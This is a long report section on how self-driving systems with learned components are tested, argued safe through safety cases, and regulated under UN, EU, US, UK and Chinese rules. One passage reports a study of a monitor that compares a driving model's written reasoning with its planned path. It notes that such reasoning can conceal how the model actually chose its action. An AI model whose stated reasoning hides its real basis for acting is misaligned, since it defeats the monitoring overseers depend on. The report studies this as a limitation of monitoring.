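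With other networks or thresholds, full coverage is very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports unusual behaviour even after coverage was complete. For example, in the two-neuron network above, a single test at *x* = 1.5 switches on both neurons and gives the right answer, so coverage is 100%, but the network still misses the pedestrian whenever *x* is above 2.

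Researchers responded with finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's range of values on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If the training data had included values of *x* up to 3, this measure would have required a test above 2. In a large network, though, tests can reach every section of every neuron without producing the combination of values that causes a failure. The finding in the title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) undermines the main reason for using coverage as safety evidence.

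Structural coverage metrics are still used. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents a tool that calculates several of them. The paper suggests that they can help developers understand and debug a network, which is a more modest purpose than deciding when testing is complete.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No data set covers everything, so a car can also have a monitor that warns when an input is unlike the training data. The difference may be a semantic shift, in which an object of a new type appears, such as a horse-drawn carriage. It may also be a covariate shift, in which objects of familiar types look different, as pedestrians do in fog.

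*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that detection research concentrates on semantic shift. That focus suits driving poorly, since OpenPilot's simulated crashes came from sunlight and rain on ordinary roads. According to *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), earlier detectors for weather and lighting depend on a particular network design, need examples of the change in advance, or require resource-intensive generative models. It proposes using large general-purpose image networks to detect both semantic and covariate shift. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that models derived from CLIP, a well-known network of this type, also perform worse under covariate shift.

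Results also vary with the data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a monitor for networks that predict how other road users will move. The monitor measures how strongly a new example would change the network's last layer, and treats a large change as a sign of unfamiliar movement. It detected abnormal driving well in one data set, but the pattern of results differed between data sets. A developer would therefore have to test such a monitor on the roads where it will be used and with the same sensors.

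Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of familiar scenes. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then 100,000 scenes produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the car does after an alarm, which whole-system simulation can test. The simulator may distort the results, though, because a detector tuned on real images could treat every rendered image as unfamiliar.

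Networks also make mistakes on familiar scenes, and a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs isn't designed to catch those mistakes.

### Uncertainty with a guarantee

A network can also output a confidence score with each prediction. The scores are calibrated if, for example, predictions with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Networks often aren't calibrated, but conformal prediction can add a guaranteed margin of error to any network's predictions without access to its internals.

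Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. An engineer tests it on 99 examples with known distances that were not used in training, and sorts its errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the system reports every new estimate as plus or minus 1.8 metres. If a new example is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the true distance is within the margin at least 90% of the time.

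This proviso, called exchangeability, requires the examples to be equally probable in any order. Random, independent samples from the same traffic meet it, but successive video frames don't, and neither do a summer calibration set and a winter drive. The guarantee can therefore fail when conditions shift, which is when a margin of error is most valuable.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of driving is at night, the margin could be right 95% of the time by day and only 45% at night and still meet a 90% guarantee. Very strong guarantees need a lot of data. With 99 examples, the method can't guarantee more than 99%, and a one-in-a-million error rate would take about a million. Two of the competition's verification tools use the same idea for networks too large for exact methods, and Ladner and colleagues note that the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

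### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex architecture removes the need to prove anything about the learned controller. A second, much simpler controller stands by, and a switch gives it control before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

When a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second, the backup needs 26.25 metres to stop it, assuming the reaction time and brakes of the earlier cut-in example. The switch has to act whenever the learned controller's next command would leave less than that distance to the obstacle. Engineers then need to verify only the stopping-distance formula, the switch and the brakes, and can replace the network without repeating the proof.

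The argument depends on knowing where the obstacle is. If the switch gets its distances from the same camera network as the learned controller, neither will detect a pedestrian that the network misses. A separate sensor such as radar reduces this risk but may not remove it, because the radar and the camera network might both perform poorly in heavy rain, just as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

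The backup also needs a safe action to take. A car can usually brake, although a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Simulation is the natural way to measure how often the switch intervenes and what happens next.

### Driving systems built as one network

Many of these methods assume that the network produces an output whose correctness can be checked, such as pedestrian labels. An end-to-end driving network may have no such output. A robustness proof could show that small pixel changes never alter its steering by more than one degree, but not that the steering was right.

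*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer type, the vision-language-action model, which joins a network trained on images and text to a part that outputs driving actions. Some designs do everything in one model, while others divide the work between two systems. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such models may brake for objects that aren't there or fail to detect pedestrians. They are also slow, so a correct decision can come too late. In the earlier cut-in example, the ego vehicle closed at 15 metres per second and stopped with 3.8 metres to spare, so an extra quarter of a second of delay would use up nearly all of that margin.

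Some of these models write out their reasoning before choosing a path, which seems to give testers something to inspect. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines whether a monitor could compare the written reasoning with the planned path while the car is driving, using 150 such pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model. A mismatch can be a useful warning, but some unsafe paths agreed with the reasoning and false alarms were common, so the check is not a complete safety monitor. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* cautions that a written explanation can conceal how the model chose its action. It also notes that developers may use language only in training and leave the large language model out of the car, in which case there would be no written reasoning to monitor.

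*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the reliability of these models in real driving as still unclear, and tests how camera corruption affects their accuracy and calibration.

Since testers can't check the parts separately, they have to change the scene to learn what the model relies on. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends these counterfactual tests because a model can score well by using shortcuts that an average score doesn't reveal. In a simulator, a tester can remove the pedestrian from a crossing and run the scene again. If the car still brakes in the same place, it may have been responding to the road markings, and it could fail to brake for someone who crosses where there are no markings.

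## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A simulated failure rate, a set of track tests and a proof about one network each provide evidence about part of a car's safety. The safety case has to show that together they are enough to justify putting the car on the road.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts that people can trust. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, in which the top claim branches into narrower ones and evidence supports the claims at the bottom.

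A defeater is a reason why part of the case might fail. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a defeater can challenge a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. Suppose a developer argues that a car is safe in rain because it passed 10,000 simulated runs. A real crash in the rain would count against the claim, and a bug in the simulator would count against the evidence. If all the runs took place in dry weather, the argument would fail even if the results were accurate.

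### A safety case for cut-ins

The claim "the vehicle handles cut-ins safely in its ODD" is too vague to test. Suppose the ODD is dry motorways, and the developer restates the claim as "the vehicle crashes in fewer than one in 100,000 cut-ins". At the earlier rate of one cut-in every 1,000 miles, that means fewer than one crash per 100 million miles. The developer offers four pieces of evidence, with figures that are plausible but invented for this example.

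| Evidence | What it is meant to show | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event simulation, with two crashes per million cut-ins | The car seldom crashes in simulated cut-ins | The sampler missed a kind of failure, or the traffic model has too few very close cut-ins |
| Simulator credibility report | The real car would survive nearly every cut-in that the simulated car survives | The developer has retrained the camera network since the comparison, or nobody compared results in low sun |
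| 60 track tests without a crash | The real car brakes as early and as hard as the simulated one | The dummy car is easier to detect than real traffic, or the team chose easy gaps |
| In-service monitoring | Real cut-ins are as frequent and as close as the traffic model assumes | The car records no cut-in when it fails to detect the other vehicle |

The case depends mostly on the credibility report, although the table makes its four supports look similar in strength. The simulated crash rate accounts for two of the ten crashes allowed per million cut-ins, so the claim holds only if fewer than about eight in a million simulated passes would be crashes in reality. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing that directly would take about 375,000 matched real tests without a crash. Sixty crash-free track tests support only a claim that the car crashes in fewer than 5% of such cut-ins. They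 are useful for checking the simulated brakes and delays, but the safety case still needs an argument that links those checks to the limit of eight in a million.

Monitoring has the same imbalance, since it reveals errors in the cut-in rate much sooner than errors in the crash rate. A fleet that drives a million miles a month should meet about 1,000 cut-ins, so if cut-ins are three times as common, the developer will know within weeks. But if the car crashes twice as often as the claim allows, the fleet will still average only one such crash every 50 months.

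The evidence can also be sound without establishing the top claim. The car might avoid the vehicle ahead by braking so hard that the one behind hits it. If the simulator counted only collisions with the vehicle that cut in, all four pieces of evidence could be sound and the car could still be dangerous.

The developer can resolve that defeater by rerunning the simulations and counting rear-end collisions. Excluding low sun from the ODD would deal with another, at some commercial cost. The developer can never fully rule out that the sampler missed a kind of failure, so this must stay in the case as a residual doubt that somebody accepts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a case has failed if it contains a significant doubt that nobody can eliminate or mitigate.

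### What the engineering standards require

Five documents matter most for automated cars. They overlap, and a developer would normally use several of them together.

| Standard | Subject | Where simulation enters | Current edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults | Injecting faults, such as a dead camera, into a simulated car | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | Testing known dangerous situations and searching for unknown ones | First, 2022 |
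| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives without supervision | As evidence whose accuracy the case has to justify | Third, 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Supplying artificial data and testing the component inside the vehicle | First, 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, testing and monitoring of a complete ADS | As one method of verifying and validating the whole system | First, 2025 |

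One part of ISO 26262 deals with confidence in software tools, which can include the simulator. A new edition is in preparation, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* lists 14 October 2026 as the start of a 12-week ballot on the draft of that part.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the kind of hazard behind the Tempe crash. Its stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are incomplete specifications, such as one that leaves out jaywalkers, and components that perform too poorly. ISO had a revision at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

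UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, is about the safety case itself. It includes long lists of things that a design team might forget. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, so a company could follow every clause and still have a bad argument. The third edition added autonomous lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

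ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two older ISO standards to components that learn from data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among countries than a full standard. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole system, including what happens after deployment. It applies only to level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and level 4 systems, which need no human within their ODD. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, eight months after publication.

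### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method, gives engineers a process for arguing that a particular network is good enough, something none of the above provides. Each stage has an argument template to fill in.

A camera network might have to detect cars cutting in. In the earlier example with a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the ego vehicle starts braking after half a second and stops with 3.75 metres to spare.

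1. **Safety assurance scoping.** Engineers identify which of the car's safety requirements depend on the network. Here, the car must start braking within 0.7 seconds, which would leave it 0.75 metres short of the other car.
2. **Safety requirements for the network.** They translate this into something the network can be tested against. The extra 0.2 seconds is four images at 20 images per second, so the network may miss the other car in at most four images more than the planned half-second allows.
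3. **Data management.** They specify what the data must contain, such as motorcycles and lorries as well as cars, and set some of it aside for verification.
4. **Model learning.** They train the network, test it on development data, and record why they chose this design over others.
5. **Model verification.** People who did not train the network test it on the data set aside, and prove what they can about it.
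6. **Model deployment.** Engineers install the network in the car, test the complete system in simulation and on roads, and plan for what the car does when the network is wrong.

When the network fails at one stage, the engineers return to an earlier one. If it misses motorcycles, for example, they may need more data or a different design.

*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023) presents the complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. Borg and colleagues took its network through all six stages, showing that the method works for a small demonstrator with a deliberately narrow ODD.

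The translation at stage 2 is the hardest step to extend to newer cars. An end-to-end network produces no detections to count, so its requirements are much the same as those for the whole car.

### How safe is safe enough

Developers derive limits such as one crash in 100,000 cut-ins from an acceptance criterion, which is a rule for how much risk to tolerate. The main candidate criteria can give different limits.

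Suppose human drivers in a city cause ten deaths per billion miles, killing seven vehicle occupants and three pedestrians. Suppose also that automated cars would cause eight deaths over the same distance, killing three occupants and five pedestrians.

The car is 20% safer than human drivers on average, so it passes a test based on the average. But it raises pedestrian deaths by two-thirds, so it fails a rule that no group of road users may be worse off. Most of the people who benefit chose to ride in cars, while many of those who are worse off did not choose the added risk.

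A third criterion, from British law, requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A developer must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose an infrared camera costs $500 per car and would prevent two of the five pedestrian deaths. If each car drives 200,000 miles, it takes 5,000 cars to cover a billion miles. Their cameras would cost $2.5 million, or $1.25 million for each death prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than ten times that. The developer would therefore have to fit the camera even though the car was already safer than human drivers, and pedestrians would then be no worse off than before.

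The phrase "no unreasonable risk" in ISO 21448 doesn't settle the example. ISO 26262 defines "unreasonable" by what society finds morally unacceptable in a given context, which leaves room for judgement. A regulator could decide that a car that sometimes drives into a clearly visible pedestrian poses an unreasonable risk, however good its average safety is.

The rule about groups has problems too. If the groups are small enough, almost any change makes one of them worse off, so a strict version would reject a car that saved hundreds of people and endangered a few. The rule also takes more evidence to check. In this city, about 300 million miles without a death would show that the car matches the overall human rate, but it would take a billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that the car matches the human rate for pedestrians.

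A safety case should therefore name its criterion and report harm to each major group separately. An average alone would have hidden the pedestrians.

### A safety case for SimLingo

SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that drives a simulated car using one camera and can take instructions in plain language. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it partly in a "dreaming" mode, in which it predicts how it would carry out an instruction, even a dangerous one, without driving. Outside that mode, they trained it to reject unsafe instructions.

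Letting passengers give a car instructions creates a new hazard, because the car might obey an instruction to reverse when someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case around this problem. It starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment, which rates each hazard by how severe, likely and controllable it is. It lists five functions of the model and nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. It also adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

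The safety case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Two of its subclaims are that the model rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, and each is broken down by driving situation. The case applies only within the CARLA simulator, where the other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.

This is a useful way to organise the problem, and other developers could reuse the structure, but it is weak evidence that SimLingo is safe. Yu and colleagues report no new tests of the model. They look for evidence in the system's existing documents, and the published evidence is about other things. Renz and colleagues tested SimLingo only in simulation. In the dreaming test, the model predicted a suitable manoeuvre for about 73% of instructions, but that figure measures how often it follows instructions, not whether it refuses unsafe ones. On Bench2Drive, it completed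 only 67% of routes without an infraction.

Yu and colleagues also cite good results on the CARLA Leaderboard as a sign of these systems' potential. The version of SimLingo on that leaderboard had no language ability, and its best score, the highest at the time, was 6.87 out of 100. That score is better evidence of the test's difficulty than of the system's safety.

Two other studies from 2026 tested SimLingo more severely, though neither was a response to the safety case. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 100 routes with roadworks, jaywalkers and pedestrians hidden from view. SimLingo's driving score was 41, compared with 85 on Bench2Drive, and it collided on 45 of the routes. In one run on a stormy night, a child came into view 0.65 seconds before impact, and the car hit the child at 36 km/h without sustained braking. Few drivers could have stopped in that time,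 but a careful driver might have been going more slowly.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim about safe instructions. It started the car twice in the same scene and gave it a different feasible instruction each time, such as turning left or going straight on. A car that always turns left would complete half of these instructions while ignoring them, so the important figure is how often the car completes both. SimLingo did so in two of 192 pairs under strict criteria and in 36% under looser ones, so some of the failures were manoeuvres that the car began properly but did not finish.

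You et al. also tested six cases in which the car should not simply obey. Two called for a refusal, and the six main models refused correctly in three of 12 attempts. LMDrive made two of those refusals, so SimLingo refused correctly at most once in its two attempts. Two attempts are too few to establish a refusal rate, but they are more direct evidence about the claim than anything in SimLingo's own results.

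### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

The method that Yu and colleagues used has a step for finding evidence for each claim, but no explicit step for finding evidence against it. Nancy Leveson considers this a general danger of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful evidence favourably. People asked to show that the same system is unsafe would look elsewhere and find different evidence. She would prefer engineers to put their effort into hazard analysis, which starts from what could go wrong.

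The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed the fleet's safety case, which should have identified the danger from fuel near a hot air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that most of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer.

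One reply to Leveson is to have an independent assessor review the case. For the Nimrod, the Ministry of Defence used QinetiQ as its independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports. An assessor needs enough time and access to do the work, and the authority to stop the project. To be independent in practice, it also needs to know that an unfavourable review won't lose it the next contract.

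Another reply is to make developers write down the defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a scheme in which engineers report how many defeaters they have resolved out of the total. This shows that somebody looked for objections, but the score is easy to inflate. A team that has resolved nine of ten defeaters can reach 99 of 100 by adding 90 trivial ones and resolving them all, even if the one left unresolved is that the car cannot detect motorcycles.

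In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby present a framework that limits arguments to five kinds of building block, which makes gaps in the reasoning easier to find. It also requires a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The finished case records each defeater and the response to it. Assessors consider the positive argument, the objections and the remaining doubts. But Bloomfield and Rushby let practitioners decide how much confidence is enough, so a determined developer could still call a serious doubt acceptable.

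These replies work best together. A list of defeaters gives an assessor something specific to check, and the assessor can add any the developer would prefer to leave out. For SimLingo, an obvious defeater is that nobody had measured how often the model refuses a dangerous instruction while driving. An outsider could have built a test for this within weeks.

It is uncertain whether safety cases lead to better decisions. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill studied this question for NASA in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), drawing on more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of safety cases and set out the evidence for and against each. Interviews and project reports can show that engineers find safety cases helpful, but not that the engineers would have made worse decisions without them.

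Accident records don't show whether safety cases improve safety either. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so any later improvement could have come from either change. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take a driving system with known faults, give one group of reviewers a safety case and another group the raw test reports, and count how many faults each group finds.

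## What road-vehicle regulators require

In most of the world's large car markets, the law will soon require manufacturers to have a safety case. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in Geneva where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, voted for the first international rules on automated driving systems. A manufacturer's obligations under these rules depend on the country, because the forum put them into two treaties with different legal effects.

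### One set of rules, two treaties

The rules take the form of UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement whose 62 parties include the EU, Britain and Japan. Once an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The rules take the form of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. That agreement does not provide for mutual recognition, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Each country decides through its own lawmaking process whether to adopt all or part of the text, and Sidley notes that a country may also set stricter rules.

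No. 185 becomes law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement (at least 13 of the 62) object. The formal notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so (United Nations, 2026). An official of the UN working party that drafted the rules also told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month", which may refer to the notice itself, sent five weeks after the vote. The Global Technical Regulation has no comparable date, because it binds nobody until a country writes it into national law.

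### From audit to approval

To get approval under No. 185, a manufacturer must first have a safety management system with regular internal and external audits. It then presents a safety case for the vehicle, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The authority judges whether each test environment, including the simulator, is good enough to support the claims based on it. If it has doubts, it can demand demonstrations, further audits or more tests.

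The authority also runs confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission note on the draft, published by UNECE, assessors choose these tests based on what the system does, where it is designed to work and which scenarios the safety case relies on. The tests can take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. For example, if a car is approved only for dry motorways, an assessor could wet the track and check whether the car detects that it should no longer be driving itself.

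After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

The driving requirements contain very few numbers. Sidley quotes one requirement from the draft, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Nobody can prove that about a car in traffic, so the manufacturer argues that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and the authority decides whether to accept the argument.

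Requiring a safety case is unusual in vehicle regulation. A rule for brakes can set a maximum stopping distance because a car's stopping distance changes little from one day to the next. A driving system may pass a test and later fail it because of a small change, such as a cyclist wearing a different coat. The UN rules also have to cover cars, buses, lorries and small urban vehicles, and no single set of manoeuvres would suit them all. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose group did some of the research behind the rules, calls the safety case a departure from traditional regulation and describes the rules as technology-neutral.

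### Who can turn down a weak argument

During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether countries that receive an already approved vehicle would also have the authority's powers under No. 185. The British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval has them, according to UNECE session reports.

That answer makes the choice of first authority very important. It matters little which country's engineers run a brake test, but one authority might reject a safety case that another accepts, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply. Once one authority grants approval, every other country that applies No. 185 has to accept it. If one of those countries later finds that the cars break the rules, it can complain to the authority that approved them, but the cars will already be on its roads.

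The Commission seems to recognise the problem. Its proposals for a second phase of the rules, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, include common provisions for auditing safety management systems and mutual recognition of the resulting certificates. Common audits would make authorities more consistent in how they check a company's processes, but would do less to make them equally good at finding flaws in an argument about simulated pedestrians.

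An official guidance document is supposed to help with that. The May 2026 draft covers the structure of a safety case, the credibility of simulation, confirmatory tests and thresholds for reporting events. UNECE says the document is explanatory and creates no new obligations. The forum will consider it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first applications could therefore arrive more than a month before the guidance is adopted. Some governments wanted to finish it sooner, while others warned that changing the timetable could disrupt their national consultations.

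In a September 2026 paper, the UK also listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. It asked whether the whole assessment section should be aligned, simplified or removed. An authority that wants to reject a safety case on one of these points could end up arguing about the regulation rather than the car's safety.

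The drafters have not fully settled whom the car must protect. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters agreed to revisit the proposal after the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

### The European Union's older and more detailed rules

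The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. UN Regulation No. 185 does not automatically replace them, because UN regulations can enter EU law either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

Regulation 2022/1426 allows three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. It defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under this definition, a driverless shuttle has to be at least as safe as a bus with a professional driver, which is a harder target than the average private car.

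On its most natural reading, the word "overall" in the EU definition would allow the automated cars in the previous section's invented city, which reduced total deaths from ten to eight per billion miles but raised pedestrian deaths from three to five. A separate clause says that the system must not put the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it. But this clause may not rule out a car that kills more pedestrians because its camera detects them badly, since poor detection is not a ranking of whose lives matter more.

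The regulation also gives a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, in a footnote that describes it as "indicative" and says it "could be considered" when a system enters the market. A car that misses this figure does not automatically fail, because the manufacturer may use other measures and methods if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The binding text only requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology.

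A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would be hard to enforce in any case. Supporting that rate takes about 30 million hours of driving without a death, and EU rules have limited most driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. If a manufacturer added 1,500 vehicles every year and each ran ten hours a day, the fleet would need nearly three years to accumulate those hours.

For particular manoeuvres, though, the European Commission did set numerical limits.

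| Situation | What the vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision, if nobody has cut in |
| A pedestrian in full view crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A cyclist in full view crosses at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist emerges from behind an obstacle | Cut the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |
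| Another vehicle cuts in | Avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a calculated limit |

The crossing rules in the table apply to urban and rural roads. For a vehicle without standing or unbelted passengers, the cut-in limit in seconds is

*v*/12 + 0.25,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time margin needed to lose that speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. The other quarter of a second allows 0.1 seconds to begin braking and half of the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force.

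The ego vehicle in the earlier example would fail this test. It took half a second to react, and it hit a car that cut in 30 metres ahead when the closing speed was 17 metres per second. The time to collision was 30/17, or 1.76 seconds, and the limit at that speed is 1.67 seconds, so the rule required it to avoid the crash. (The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.)

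These limits are firmer than any known from the UN text, but a manufacturer can depart from the prescribed parameters if it documents its own assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk, and supports them with monitoring data from the road.

The approval authority checks the safety case through "targeted spot checks and tests", which must also establish that the company follows the processes it describes. Once the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk legally counts as acceptable for putting the vehicle type into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the vehicle's lifetime. Member states can still regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic, so an approved robotaxi may need local permission to carry passengers.

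In March 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation as a first step towards lifting the limit of 1,500, starting with automated valet parking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then added these systems to the list for vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. The parking rules are stricter in several ways. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path, without the allowances for late cut-ins. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user its system can detect and so has some influence over how hard the tests are.

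It makes sense that the EU started with car parks when lifting its limit on vehicle numbers. A car at walking pace can stop within a metre or so, so regulators can reasonably require it never to hit anything in front of it. That requirement would be too strict on a motorway, where even an attentive driver cannot avoid a lorry tyre that bursts ten metres ahead.

### Self-certification in the United States

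In the United States, a manufacturer can sell a car without prior government approval, but it must certify that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. If a defect appears later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and seek a recall. Federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective. They cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags, but no federal standard covers how well an automated system drives.

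Many of the standards also assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project that examined 81 of them to see how they apply to new vehicle designs, particularly automated ones. This work removes obstacles for a car without a steering wheel, but it does not create a test of how such a car drives.

The UN text fits the US system badly because "free from unreasonable risk" is hardly a specific and objective standard, and the US has no approval authority to read the safety case. NHTSA requested public comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), including on how the US position might relate to future domestic action. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements. The United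 States voted for the text in June, but Sidley had predicted in March that the country "almost certainly will not" copy it into US regulations.

NHTSA has so far chosen voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation on a new edition, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, verification and validation, and driverless deployment. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. American companies could write much the same documents as European ones, but no authority would have to read them before the cars go on sale.

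The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework. For now, states fill part of the gap in federal regulation. California, for instance, requires permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, so it can refuse to let a robotaxi company operate there.

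### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different benchmark from the EU definition. The government must write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles.

A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Suppose that such people drive a tenth of the miles in the invented city and cause four of the ten deaths in every billion miles. The other drivers cause six deaths in 900 million miles, or 6.7 per billion. An automated car with eight deaths per billion miles would be safer than the city's average but more dangerous than its careful drivers, so it would meet a benchmark set at the average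 but fail the British one.

The stricter benchmark is also harder to measure. Crash statistics cover all drivers, and nobody records how many miles careful drivers travel. A manufacturer would have to estimate careful drivers' crash rate, perhaps with a model of how an attentive driver reacts, and the authority would have to judge the model. The same difficulty will arise under the UN rules, since UN News reports that they require an automated system to match or exceed a competent human driver.

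In addition to vehicle approval, the Act requires a minister to authorise each type of automated vehicle and a named company to take responsibility for how it drives. The company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Khastgir expected Britain's first automated passenger service trials to begin before the end of 2026.

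### China's mandatory standard

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN's notice on No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and lorries with level 3 or level 4 systems. If the person in a level 3 vehicle fails to take over when asked, the system must bring the vehicle to a safer state by itself.

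According to UNECE session reports, the Chinese representative in Geneva said that China's rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation but add further, more detailed provisions. Countries that voted for the same text can therefore end up with very different laws. A Chinese manufacturer will face a binding national standard, while an American one may face voluntary guidance.

### Flexible arguments or fixed limits

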